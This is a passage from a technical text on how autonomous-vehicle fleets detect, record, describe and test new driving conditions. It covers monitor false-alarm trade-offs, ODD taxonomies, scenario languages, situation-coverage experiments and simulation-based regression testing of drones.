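In SelfOracle's altered conditions, about one window in 17 came before a failure. New conditions are much rarer on real roads. Suppose a fleet records a million three-second windows, about what 35 cars produce in a day, and 100 of them contain a new condition that the cars mishandle. Assume the monitor performs as SelfOracle did, with the false alarm rates from normal driving.

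| Threshold | Found, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Review time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77 | About 46,000 | 1 in 600 | 770 hours |
| 1% | 56 | About 2,000 | 1 in 37 | 34 hours |

The stricter threshold loses 21 of the events but saves more than 700 hours of work. At a 77% detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 13,000 windows for half of the alarms to be correct.

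A slower second check, run on a large computer after the drive, can reduce the number of recordings people need to review. If it keeps 90% of the real events and 1% of the false alarms, the lenient threshold leaves about 69 real events among 530 recordings, which one person could review in nine hours. This assumes the two checks make different mistakes. If the second uses the same features as the first, it will tend to repeat the first check's false alarms. Reviewers can also group similar alarms and look at a few from each group, since thousands may come from the same patch of glare.

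### Separate triggers for novelty and failure

Dario and colleagues note that machine-learning models in general can handle unusual inputs without failing and can fail on ordinary ones. This affects what a car should record.

| | The car drives well | The car drives badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Ordinary driving, of which a small random sample is enough | A car sets off again beside a stopped school bus |
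| **Unusual input** | A car stops correctly at a signal wrapped in plastic sheeting | A car drives through a dark signal |

A novelty trigger would probably have missed the school bus failures after Waymo's August 2025 release, because school buses and waiting cars are common. A safety rule against moving off while a stop arm is out could have caught them if the car had recognised the arm. A failure trigger would miss the wrapped signal, which the car handled correctly, but that recording is still worth keeping because retraining could spoil the correct behaviour. Similarly, an event that counts as a false alarm for an emergency braking system may be a useful regression test.

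Separate triggers also help reviewers decide what to do with a recording. A failure in a familiar scene suggests looking for a fault in the model or the planner, whereas an unusual scene may call for more training data. Other alarms come from hardware problems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred cameras and vibrating sensor mounts among the reasons inputs change. These problems need repair, although engineers may want to keep some of the recordings to test how the car copes with damaged sensors.

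### Reports from outside the vehicle

Every monitor described so far depends on the vehicle's own sensors, and often on how the vehicle interprets their data. Complaints, traffic citations and other people's cameras provide evidence that is independent of both. For example, the school bus cameras in Austin recorded violations whether or not the cars had recognised the buses.

Operators can also use outside reports to estimate how many violations their monitors miss. Suppose bus cameras in one district record 20 violations, and the monitors flagged 15 of them. The monitors' detection rate is about 75%. If they flagged 60 confirmed violations in that district altogether, the true number is probably around 60 / 0.75, or 80. This estimate assumes that the cameras and monitors detect violations independently. If both tend to detect the most blatant violations, the real total is higher.

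Random checks of unflagged driving are a weaker substitute when failures are rare. In the example with a million windows, the lenient monitor misses 23 events among about 954,000 unflagged windows. Someone who watched 3,000 of those windows at random would have a 7% chance of seeing at least one missed event.

Outside reports have gaps too. They arrive late, come mostly from places with cameras and people, and omit errors that nobody noticed. A complaint may give only a street and an approximate time, so the operator can use it only if the car's recording still exists. This is a reason to keep at least a compact log of all driving for several weeks.

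### What a recording must contain

A recording becomes a test only if engineers can run a later release on it and judge the result.

| Content | Why a later test needs it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | A new perception model needs the original images and lidar returns. A list of detected objects would leave out whatever the old model failed to see. |
| Internal outputs | Detections, predictions, planned paths and messages to remote assistants show which part failed, and let engineers check that a replay reproduces the event. |
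| The time before the trigger | Alarms come late, and some failures depend on what the car saw earlier, such as a police officer who is now hidden from view. |
| The time after the trigger | A car may stop correctly for a school bus and set off too soon, so the recording has to continue until the bus leaves. |
| Software, map and monitor versions | Engineers need them to rerun the old release and to know which threshold caused the alarm. |
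| Location and time | These link the event to maps, weather, outside reports and other recordings of the same power cut. |
| Exposure counts | Failures mean little without the number of times that cars met the condition and handled it. |

Exposure counts need almost no storage, because a car can add one to a counter whenever it passes a signal or a stopped school bus. They also supply the denominators for safety performance indicators, the running measures that support a safety case. A car cannot count a bus it fails to recognise, but counts based on maps or bus timetables avoid part of that problem.

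Sensor data take up far more space. If each alarm in the earlier example saves a 30-second clip, the lenient threshold keeps up to 46% of all driving, because each false alarm about a three-second window saves a clip ten times as long. The stricter threshold keeps about 2%. If a car produces 200 megabytes of compressed data a second, each clip is 6 gigabytes and the lenient threshold saves about 276 terabytes. An operator could instead send a short summary over the mobile network, store the clip in the car and fetch it at the depot if a reviewer wants it. The car then needs enough storage to hold the clip until a reviewer decides whether to request it.

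The recordings also show people who never agreed to take part, including children at school bus stops, and where and when they were seen. Blurring faces and number plates protects them but changes the test, because a pedestrian detector may respond differently to a blurred face. An operator can keep the originals for a limited set of safety tests, restrict who may view them and delete the rest on a schedule. Deleting recordings sooner protects more people but makes it more likely that the relevant recording will be gone by the time someone complains.

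### How collection biases the tests

Failure alarms select the hardest moments, so the conditions they collect are not a random sample of what a fleet meets. A retrained car that fails 10% of the tests made from these conditions will not necessarily fail 10% of the time on the road. The Good–Turing estimate of unseen conditions would also be misleading if it were calculated from alarms alone, because it needs a log of all encounters or a random sample of them.

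A more serious bias comes from events that the monitor and the car both miss. If both depend on the same image features, a condition that those features don't capture will cause failures without triggering alarms. The collection will contain no such events, and each new release will pass the tests built from it. Random samples, outside reports and monitors built on different principles reduce this risk.

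The operator's decisions also affect which conditions get recorded. Cars that avoid flooded roads record no floods, and a company that suspends freeway driving stops recording new kinds of lane closure just when it needs them. It can use recordings from cars with human drivers instead, but those drivers will approach the closures differently.

Engineers can correct for known differences in selection by recording each clip's chance of being saved and weighting the clip by the inverse of that chance. Suppose a car keeps every flagged clip and a random one in 1,000 of the others. In an estimate of overall risk, each randomly saved clip counts as 1,000 clips and each flagged clip counts as one. Weighting cannot correct for conditions that had no chance of being saved.

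### Recalibrating the monitor after retraining

Retraining the car changes what its monitors should flag. In the distance example, adding dark signals to the reference images lowers a dark signal's score to nearly zero. If engineers keep the old reference set, the monitor will keep flagging a condition they have already collected. Even after retraining, the condition may cause failures, so a failure trigger should still cover it.

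Monitors that use the driving network's own outputs depend even more directly on the release. Suppose 5% of normal scores exceeded the threshold under the old release, but the retrained network produces lower scores everywhere, so only 0.5% now exceed it. Alarms fall by 90%, which might look like an improvement in driving even if the car fails as often as before. Retraining can also change which conditions affect the network. He and Schumann compared two networks for the same taxiing task and found that dirt on the lens affected them differently, so a map of the dangerous regions for one would be wrong for the other.

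Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested how to update an autoencoder monitor with data from use. They kept the driving network fixed and ran it on three simulated tracks. They treated a flagged image as a likely false alarm if the car seemed to be driving well, judged either by its distance from the centre of the road or by how much the network's steering varied under dropout. They then retrained the monitor, giving more weight to images it had reconstructed badly.

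In the configuration they judged best, likely false alarms in sunny weather fell from an average of 149 images per track to 11. In separate tests with increasing rain, the share of failures that the monitor predicted three seconds ahead rose from 73% to 91%, and the share of alarms that were correct rose from 70% to 90%. An alternative method that duplicated the false alarms in the training set and thinned out the other images also reduced false alarms, but it did more damage to the monitor's reconstruction of familiar scenes. On one track, it made the monitor regress, flagging many images that it had previously accepted.

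The results show that a monitor can learn from use without losing its ability to predict failures, at least on these tracks, but not what happens when the driving network changes too. The method also depends on how well it measures good driving. A car that drives past a stopped school bus may be centred in its lane and show little uncertainty. The method would then treat an alarm about the bus as false and train the monitor to ignore similar scenes. Stocco and Tonella acknowledge the general risk that a monitor becomes less sensitive when the car appears to cope with inputs that should count as anomalies.

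After each retraining, an operator therefore needs to set the thresholds again, using normal drives kept out of training. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of robot control, likewise calls for separate clean data for calibration and measurements of false alarms, misses and usable warning time. Recorded failures of the old release are only a partial check on the new monitor, because the new release may handle those situations correctly, leaving the monitor nothing to detect. Engineers can add simulated faults, as Ayerdi and colleagues did with their badly trained networks. Running the old and new monitors on the same recordings helps to separate a change in the car's driving from a change in what the monitor detects.

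## How to describe a new condition so that it can be tested

To test the condition behind a recording, engineers need a description that leads them to other instances of the same problem.

Take a constructed example. At dusk, in the rain, a school bus has stopped on the far side of a two-lane street with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A delivery truck parked ahead of the bus hides the lights and the arm from a robotaxi coming the other way at 25 mph. They come into view when the car is 14 metres from the place where it should stop. The car brakes at once but stops 2 metres too late, because on the wet road it needs 16 metres:

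stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a) = 11.2 × 0.5 + 11.2² / (2 × 6) ≈ 16 metres

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the reaction time in seconds and a is the braking in metres per second squared.

Engineers can represent this event in four ways.

| Representation | What it keeps | What it loses | What a tester can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Everything the sensors recorded | Any indication of what mattered | Almost nothing |
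| List of attributes | Road type, weather, light and traffic, in terms that other recordings share | Positions, timing and what hid what | The combination of attributes |
| Scenario with parameters | Positions, movements and the relations between them | Real reflections and sensor noise, and anything the engineer left out | Every parameter that has a range |
| Point in a learned feature space | Similarity to other recordings, including features nobody has named | The meaning of each number | Which nearby recordings to retrieve |

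Engineers can replay the raw log, but they can't search it for hidden buses until someone has labelled it. They still need to keep it because they may have to derive the other three representations from it again.

### Lists of attributes

An ODD taxonomy is a standard list of attributes for describing where and when a vehicle may drive. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides one for automated road vehicles. It has three main groups: scenery, such as roads, junctions and signs; environmental conditions, such as weather, light and connectivity; and dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself.

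ISO 34503 was developed from a British specification by Khastgir (2020), *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, which gives numerical bands for many attributes. For example, moderate rain is between 2.5 and 7.6 millimetres an hour, and low light is between 1 and 2,000 lux, with night below that range and day above it. BSI, the British standards body, has since replaced the specification with *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), a guide to applying ISO 34503.

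In these terms, the recording's attributes are minor road, undivided, wet surface, moderate rain, low light, parked vehicles, and special vehicle present. Engineers can find other recordings with the same attributes, count them, and see which combinations no test includes.

The list has no sequence of events. ISO distinguishes the ODD from the scenario, which adds behaviour, events and triggers. More seriously, this failure was caused by one object hiding another, and Khastgir's taxonomy has no attribute for that.

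### When the taxonomy has no word for the cause

Suppose the fleet has recorded 200 stopped school buses on wet roads at dusk. In ten cases a parked vehicle hid the stop arm, and the cars drove past six of those ten buses. They also drove past two of the 190 buses in plain view. Engineers using only the existing attributes see eight failures in 200, or 4%, but can't tell why they happened.

The engineers retrain the system and build 200 simulated tests from the same attributes. Every simulated bus is in plain view, because no attribute specifies whether a bus is hidden. Even if the retraining achieved nothing, the new release would fail only about two of these tests, or 1%. The fall from 4% to 1% would look like a successful repair. With an attribute for hidden signals, the original data would have shown a failure rate of 60% at hidden buses and 1% at the others.

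When recordings share every attribute but have different outcomes, the description may be missing an attribute. Such gaps are normal. ISO accepts that no practical ODD definition will cover everything that occurs where a vehicle is deployed, and *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) notes that new classes and attributes may emerge as the domain changes.

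ISO lets users add an attribute to the taxonomy if it does not conflict with existing ones, has a justified place in the hierarchy, and has an objective measure. For the bus, engineers could add "distance at which a signal first comes into clear view", in metres, under traffic agents. A distance is better than "partly hidden" because two people labelling the same clip might disagree about whether a signal is partly hidden, and because engineers can compare a distance with the car's stopping distance.

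Adding the attribute also affects the ODD, because under ISO's rules an ODD that permits a general attribute permits everything beneath it. An operator whose ODD permits all traffic agents has therefore permitted hidden bus signals too, and must either test them or exclude them. The operator also has to label old recordings with the new attribute, or the condition will seem to have first occurred when the attribute was added.

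Some causes lie outside the road environment. During the San Francisco power cut, the deciding factor was the number of requests waiting for remote assistants. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), researchers working on autonomous ships have extended the ODD into an "operational envelope" that includes the capabilities of human operators and the fallbacks available.

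### Scenarios with parameters

A scenario language describes events precisely enough for a simulator to run them. ASAM, an industry standards association, maintains one called OpenSCENARIO DSL. ASAM's *6.3 Scenario abstraction* distinguishes four levels of detail, shown here for the bus.

| Level | What it fixes | The bus |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The idea, in ordinary language | A parked truck hides a school bus's signals until it is too late to stop |
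| Abstract | Formal relations, but no particular place or numbers | Any two-lane road, any school bus with its arm out, any vehicle standing between the arm and the approaching car |
| Logical | A range for each parameter | One street, car at 15–35 mph, truck 2–15 metres from the bus, rain of 0–10 mm/h |
| Concrete | One value for everything at every moment | That street, 25 mph, 6 metres, 4 mm/h |

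Turning a recorded event into an abstract scenario takes judgement. ASAM advises engineers to work out which relations make the event special and write them as constraints. Here, the essential relation is that the truck stands between the arm and the car. Without that constraint, a tool that moves the truck at random will often leave the arm in plain view of the car.

Parameters can also depend on one another. Speed and duration together determine the distance travelled, so ASAM warns that values chosen independently for all three may describe something physically impossible. Likewise, the positions of the truck, the bus and the car determine the distance at which the arm comes into view, so a tester can choose the positions or that distance, but not both.

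An operator with several recordings of hidden buses can merge them into one logical scenario, as ASAM's *B.5 Workflows for content or model developers* describes. The scenario's parameter ranges are then based on more than one event.

Software has to turn an abstract scenario into concrete runs. Mateis (2026) notes that languages such as OpenSCENARIO DSL lack a systematic method for this, and presents RoadLogic, a tool that searches for plans satisfying the scenario's constraints and then uses motion planning to turn them into drivable trajectories. ASAM points out that the more abstract a scenario is, the less certain it is that another user will produce the same runs. Engineers therefore need to save the concrete runs and reuse them to compare two releases.

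Another language, Scenic, describes a scenario as a probability distribution. *Scenic* (2020) shows a program of about 20 lines that generates many different scenes of bumper-to-bumper traffic. The programmer adds constraints on the scene and assigns probabilities to features such as the gap between cars. *ScenicRules* (2026) similarly uses ranges for a car's speed and braking force, so one program covers many scenarios. According to ASAM (2026), OpenSCENARIO DSL has no built-in probability distributions, although it can call outside functions that supply them. Scenic is therefore more convenient for an operator that wants rain and speed to vary in tests as they do on the road.

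Engineers can also sample a program to produce training data, as *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) notes for a disabled car blocking the road. If they do, recordings held out of training make a better test than more samples from the same program.

### Points in a learned feature space

A neural network can convert a whole clip into a feature vector, as some runtime monitors do with single images. Clips with similar vectors tend to look alike, so an engineer can retrieve the hundred clips nearest to the bus recording without naming anything in it.

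The nearest clip may not have the same cause as the original. Suppose the vector measures brightness, wetness and how much of the bus is hidden, and the original clip is at (0.2, 0.8, 0.9). A hidden bus on a dry day at noon is at (0.9, 0.1, 0.9), which is 0.99 away. A bus in plain view on a wet evening is at (0.2, 0.8, 0.1), which is only 0.8 away. If the cause was that the bus was hidden, the search ranks the wrong clip first. Real feature vectors have hundreds of unnamed numbers, so engineers can discover this problem only by looking at the clips the search returns.

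When a condition is described as a vector, a tester cannot reliably create a variant just by changing the vector. A generative model may turn the new vector into a picture, but the picture may not show a possible street. If engineers retrain the network that produces the vectors, they also have to recompute all of them before comparing distances again.

This representation is mainly useful for finding attributes that the taxonomy lacks. If failures with identical attributes form two clusters, a reviewer can watch clips from each and may notice that in one cluster a parked vehicle hides something. The reviewer can then add this as a new attribute and use it as a constraint in a scenario.

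### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

A description such as "this street, this truck, 25 mph" is too narrow. A release could pass by slowing down at that address, perhaps because someone edited the map, and still fail when a bus is hidden from view somewhere else.

"School bus on a wet road at dusk" is too broad a description, because most of the tests it produces will show a bus in plain view, and the old release will pass them. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) is deliberately even broader. To make systems easier to compare, it assumes that a system able to drive on a type of road can handle the markings, signs and surfaces usual there. This broad approach suits regulators and journalists, but test engineers need the details it leaves out.

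Engineers can find how broad the description should be by changing one feature of the event at a time in closed-loop simulation and rerunning the old release. The table is for a car assumed to detect the signals as soon as they come into view and to brake at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road.

| Change to the event | Distance needed | Distance available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 m | 14 m | Stops too late |
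| Remove the truck | 16.0 m | 60 m | Stops in time |
| Dry the road | 13.4 m | 14 m | Stops in time, barely |
| Slow the car to 20 mph | 11.1 m | 14 m | Stops in time |
| Move the event to noon | 16.0 m | 14 m | Stops too late |

Dusk turns out to be irrelevant, and the other features matter only because they bring the signals into view at less than the car's stopping distance. That description also covers a stop sign behind a hedge, which "hidden bus" would leave out. Tests can then check whether a fix for buses also works for stop signs behind hedges. Searching systematically for conditions similar to a recorded event is a larger task with its own methods.

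### When two recordings show the same condition

Treating two situations as the same condition assumes that the system will behave the same way in both, or at least fail the same way. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) call this assumption a *uniformity hypothesis* in *Situation coverage*. For example, a bus hidden by a truck may count as the same condition as a hidden bus on another street, but as a different condition from a visible bus on the same street as the truck.

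Engineers can test whether the recordings in a group are equivalent by running a release on several of them. Mixed results suggest that the group needs splitting. Engineers should repeat the test after retraining, because recordings that were equivalent for the old release may not be for the new one. The Good–Turing estimate of what remains unseen also depends on how finely they divide conditions.

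If five robotaxis pass the same hidden bus within ten minutes, their recordings add five encounters to the exposure count but are not independent evidence.

### Attaching exposure and uncertainty

In the example of the 200 recorded buses, a vehicle hid the stop arm on ten of them, an exposure of 5%. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the true share is about 2% to 9%. The failure rate when the arm is hidden is even less certain, because six failures in ten give an interval of 26% to 88%. Recording only "5%" and "60%" would make both figures look much more certain than they are.

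Measurements of the conditions are uncertain too. Khastgir requires anyone who specifies rainfall to state the period and area of the measurement, because rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres. A radar average of 4 mm/h, which counts as moderate rain, might mean 10 mm/h at the car, which counts as heavy. It is safer to store the number, its source and a plausible range than the band alone, and then to test across the range.

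Measurement error can also change a conclusion about cause. If the viewing distance of 14 metres could be wrong by a metre either way, the original failure is still clear, because the car needed 16 metres. But on a dry road the car needed 13.4 metres, so it might have failed there too, and engineers could not yet say that rain was part of the cause.

Exposure need not determine how many tests engineers run. ISO (2025) lists frequency among its criteria for evaluating test cases, alongside criticality, complexity and coverage. Engineers can run thousands of tests with hidden buses, then weight the failure rate by the 5% exposure when they estimate overall risk. Alexander and colleagues warn against ignoring conditions that look rare, because the estimates will be wrong. They suggest that a team wanting to exclude everything less likely than one in a million might need to set its cutoff for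 estimated likelihood as low as one in a hundred million.

### Situation coverage

*Situation coverage* is the share of possible situations that a set of tests has exercised. Ordinary software coverage measures which parts of a program the tests have run, so it cannot reveal a missing part. If no code deals with snow, tests can run every line without any snow. Alexander and colleagues proposed dividing the outside world into situations instead of dividing the program into parts.

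In one example, roads can meet a junction from four directions. Each road is present or absent, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 shapes with at least one road. The car being tested must also deal with four kinds of road user: another car, a bicycle, a heavy goods vehicle and a pedestrian. If the tests must include each shape and each road user at least once, there are 15 + 4 = 19 cases to cover. If they must include every road user at every shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60. A test set that covers 45 of the 60 has 75% coverage.

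A box should count as covered only when the encounter happens during the run. A map may contain a crossroads and a lorry that never reaches it, so Alexander and colleagues prefer to measure coverage during the run. In the bus example, the test harness would check that the truck hid the arm as the car approached. OpenSCENARIO DSL supports this, and ASAM's *7.5 Coverage* describes sampling values such as speed at chosen events and sorting them into ranges.

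Full coverage proves little by itself. For example, a car might forget how far a long lorry's rear wheels swing out in a turn. A test set could tick all 60 boxes without exposing this fault, because the boxes do not specify which way the lorry turns. Coverage of the tests also depends on coverage of the data behind them. Buermann, de Gelder and Op den Camp argue in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* that a safety assessment is only as trustworthy as the coverage of both the tests and the data.

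### Covering pairs instead of everything

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. If engineers describe hidden buses with six factors (rain, light, car speed, viewing distance, road type and traffic density) and give each factor five values, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations.

*Pair coverage* requires only that every value of each factor occurs at least once with every value of each other factor. Six factors with five values each form 15 pairs of factors, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so there are 15 × 25 = 375 combinations to cover. Each test covers 15 of them, one for each pair of factors, so at least 375 / 15 = 25 tests are necessary.

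Exactly 25 are enough. Number the values of each factor from 0 to 4, let a and b each run from 0 to 4, and set the six factors to

a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. For a = 2 and b = 4, the test is (2, 4, 1, 0, 4, 3). Any two of the six values determine a and b, so each pair of values appears in exactly one test.

The 25 tests miss most combinations of three or more factors. Six factors form 20 groups of three, each with 125 combinations of values, or 2,500 in total, and the tests cover 500 of them. If the car fails at only one combination of rain, speed and viewing distance, there is an 80% chance that the tests miss it. Broad failures are easier to catch. If the car fails whenever all three factors take either of their two worst values, that is 8 combinations in 125, and on average 1.6 of the 25 tests will hit one. Covering all 2,500 combinations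 takes 125 tests.

Pair coverage also does not test values between the chosen five, the order of events or any factor missing from the list. Some pairs may be impossible, such as heavy snow on a hot day. Leaving these out breaks the pattern, and engineers then need software to find a small set of tests that covers the remaining pairs.

### Experiments comparing coverage with chance

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, asked whether tests guided by situation coverage find more faults than random tests in the same computing time. They used MASON, a simple simulation library, to build road maps in which a car had to reach a target without hitting other cars or leaving its lane. They described each map by three distances: from the start to the target, from the last junction to the target, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. They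 divided each distance into six levels, which gave 6³ = 216 combinations.

The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 maps at random but simulated only those that fell into an empty box. The random method simulated every map it generated until it had used as much time as the coverage-guided method. The researchers ran each map with seven planted ("seeded") faults, one at a time, and repeated the whole experiment five times.

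| Average result | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps simulated | About 170 | 218 |
| Boxes covered | About 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found by the whole set | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Seeded faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | About 27% | About 20% |

Hawkins and Alexander describe the advantage as very slight, and it may not come from variety. The coverage-guided maps had longer routes, which gave the car more chances to overtake, and the biggest differences were for two faults that occur only during overtaking. The random method recorded more detections in total, about 980 against 860, because it ran more maps. In a further test, higher coverage was only weakly related to the share of runs that found a fault (r² = 0.17).

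The seeded faults were easy to find. The researchers planted 20 but used only the seven that stood out from the car's own errors, because the car had an accident in about a third of runs even with no fault planted.

Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, moved to the more realistic CARLA simulator. Their car used one camera and met another vehicle at a T-junction, with 12 combinations of routes and eight environmental factors of six levels each. The coverage-guided method favoured the values it had used least. In 100 runs with no seeded fault, coverage guidance and random generation each produced 30 crashes. Three seeded faults added 28, 21 and 7 crashes under coverage guidance, and 39, 24 and 10 under random generation.

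Proma and Alexander (2023) suspected that those faults had been too easy to find, so *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* repeats the comparison with milder ones.

| Setting that the fault changed | Normal | Tahir and Alexander | Proma and Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed to accept a detected car | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Part of the image in which a car counts as a hazard | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.2–0.8 |
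| Distance at which the car brakes | 2.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 m |

They expected coverage guidance to do better this time, but random generation again revealed more failures. The comparison was noisy, as the coverage-guided tests produced 27 crashes with the braking fault, fewer than with no fault. The earlier differences may also be noise. The largest was 69 crashes in 100 against 58, and chance would produce a gap that big in about one comparison in ten. The experiments therefore give no evidence that coverage guidance helps and only weak evidence that it does harm.

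Tahir and Alexander claim that covering junction situations evenly gives a more reliable failure rate for each one. Random generation tested some situations only a few times, so its failure rates for them were erratic. This could matter when comparing releases, since engineers need enough runs of each condition to notice a regression in it.

### A drone in a mine

In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) applied situation coverage to a simulated drone surveying a mine. The simulator reproduces the mine from laser scans of a replica. They chose five factors with two values each: whether the route turns a corner, whether an obstacle blocks it, whether it passes near a wall, whether the mine is lit and whether a person is present. This gives 2⁵ = 32 situations. A monitor checked that the drone avoided collisions and slowed down near people.

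The researchers used the guide words of a standard hazard analysis to choose faults less arbitrarily than in the earlier studies. "Late" became a three-second delay in detecting a person, "unintended" became a false collision warning every 20 seconds, and "more" became an enlarged tolerance for reaching a waypoint. All three caused violations that the monitor detected. The researchers did not compare their method with purely random testing, so the result shows that the test setup works but not that coverage improves it. A run in total darkness, in which the drone hit a bar in the mine, was more informative.

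*Targeting the Right Situations* (2026), a follow-up paper on mining drones, replaces sharp limits in the operational design domain (ODD) with fuzzy ones, so a value near a boundary can belong partly to both sides. It also tests the riskiest situations first and reports that this reduces the computing required.

### Did the idea fail, or its implementation?

Coverage guidance had little opportunity to help in the car experiments. In the 2019 study, random tests already found every fault. In CARLA, the 12 route combinations and eight factors allow about 20 million situations, of which 100 runs can sample only a tiny fraction. The method balanced each factor separately and did not try to cover their combinations.

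Coverage guidance should help most with rare situations that are quick to generate but slow to simulate. Suppose a fault appears only in one box, and one random map in 10,000 falls into that box. Simulating 218 random maps gives a 2% chance of including a map from that box. Generating 20,000 maps and simulating the first in each box raises the chance to 86%. Hawkins and Alexander likewise expect the approach to work better on mature software, whose remaining faults are harder to trigger. None of these experiments tested that prediction on mature software.

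However, the method depends on choosing the right factors. Suppose the boxes are defined by rain, light and the presence of a school bus, but not by whether anything hides the bus. The first wet evening with a bus in plain view fills its box. The method then discards every later candidate from that box, including those with hidden buses, so it can do worse than chance. Alexander and colleagues suggest filling each box several times, perhaps ten, with runs that differ at random. If 5% of the candidates contain a hidden bus, ten runs have only a 40% chance of including one. Adding the missing factor guarantees a run with a hidden bus. Recorded failures are a good place to look for such factors, but the three car experiments did not use them. In the 2019 study, Hawkins and Alexander chose their distances mostly because they were easy to implement.

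## Controlled experiments: generating tests from collected conditions

A recorded failure gives engineers a starting point that the coverage experiments lacked. They can rebuild the event in simulation and test the conditions around it:

1. Rebuild the event as a simulated scene, with its road, weather, objects and the movements of other road users.
2. Run the old release in that scene several times. If it does not behave as it did in the recording, correct the scene and repeat.
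3. Vary the parameters around their recorded values, either at fixed steps or with a search that moves towards failure.
4. Run the old and new releases on exactly the same cases, several times each.
5. Sort the cases by their pairs of results.

| Old release | New release | What the engineers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | A likely repair |
| Passes | Fails | A possible regression |
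| Fails | Fails | A remaining weakness |
| Passes | Passes, but drives differently | A change to review |
| Passes | Passes in the same way | A case to keep for later releases |

Step 2 checks that the rebuilt scene includes the cause of the failure. If the old release stops in time in that scene, a pass by the new release is not evidence that retraining fixed the failure.

Step 3 shows how far a repair extends beyond the recorded conditions. In the example of the school bus hidden by a truck, suppose the retrained car reacts in 0.3 seconds instead of 0.5. At the recorded 25 mph, it needs 13.8 metres to stop and has 14, so it passes. At 26 mph, it needs 14.7 metres and stops too late.

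### Rebuilding a drone flight from its log

*Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes Surrealist, a tool that automates the first three steps for drones. Surrealist takes the path from a real flight log and searches for a simulated obstacle that makes the simulated drone fly the same path.

Surrealist compares the two paths by dynamic time warping (DTW), which matches their points in order and adds up the distances between them:

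DTW[i, j] = d(sᵢ, tⱼ) + min(DTW[i−1, j], DTW[i, j−1], DTW[i−1, j−1])

Here d is the distance between point i of the simulated path and point j of the real one. Suppose the real drone is 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres along a line at successive moments, and the simulated one is at 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. DTW matches both simulated zeros to the first real point, so the total distance is 0. The measure therefore ignores delays, which matters little for a drone passing a fixed obstacle, but a car that brakes a second late could score well if it follows the same path.

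The search changes one property of the obstacle at a time, starting with steps of 4 metres or 30 degrees. It tries each change in both directions and keeps any improvement. It doubles the step after several moves in the same direction and halves it when neither direction helps.

MazraehKhatiri tested this on a real flight past a cargo container in an empty car park. Surrealist ran ten searches from each of two starting obstacles, on opposite sides of the flight path, and simulated every candidate five times.

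| Average over ten searches | Start 1, before | Start 1, after | Start 2, before | Start 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTW distance | 383.5 | 63.2 | 116.1 | 59.1 |
| Fréchet distance | 6.87 m | 1.14 m | 2.25 m | 1.05 m |

Repeated runs of one simulation differed by a DTW distance of about 58.5, so the search could hardly have improved further. It needed about 75 candidates from the first starting point and 65 from the second, which took roughly three hours in each case.

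The Fréchet distance is the widest gap between two paths when they are matched as closely as possible. A gap of just over a metre is small over a whole flight, but it is large for a safety test because MazraehKhatiri counts a flight as unsafe when the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. A rebuilt flight with 2 metres of clearance could correspond to a real one with less than 1 metre.

The ten searches also ended with different obstacles that produced nearly the same path. In one search, Surrealist raised the obstacle by 2 metres, turned it by 30 degrees and made it 2.8 metres taller. The result reproduces how one release behaved without necessarily reproducing the car park. A new release that flies closer or higher might respond to differences between the simulated obstacle and the real container. Engineers who know an obstacle's true dimensions can keep them fixed and let the search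 vary only the unknown properties.

### Making a flight harder

*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes Surrealist's second phase as a search for harder variations of the rebuilt flight. In the drone experiment, the harder tests instead started from a separate, constructed mission in which the drone safely passed one large building-like obstacle.

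Surrealist added a second obstacle of the same size and moved it to maximise this score:

score = −(S + 2M)

M is the drone's smallest distance from any obstacle during the flight. S is the sum of its distances from all obstacles, taken at the point on the path where that sum is lowest. The search thus favours crowded paths and, more strongly, near misses.

After about 37 candidates and four hours, the smallest distance had fallen from 3.36 metres to zero. In the resulting tests, the drone hesitated and took very different paths from run to run. It crashed in 25% of runs and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%. A new release with the same fault would have a 75% chance of completing one run without a crash and a 6% chance of completing ten. All these flights took place in the Gazebo simulator, so they show a weakness in the navigation software but not how often a real drone would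 crash.

A surrogate, a trained stand-in for the simulator, could shorten such searches. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) uses one to estimate a drone's clearance from obstacles with much less computation than a detailed simulation. Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, runs the full simulator only when the surrogate's estimate, allowing for its error, could mean either a pass or a fail. In a comparison of releases, however, a surrogate trained on the old release's behaviour may be wrong about the new one in exactly the cases where the behaviour changed.

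### Two navigation programs on the same tests

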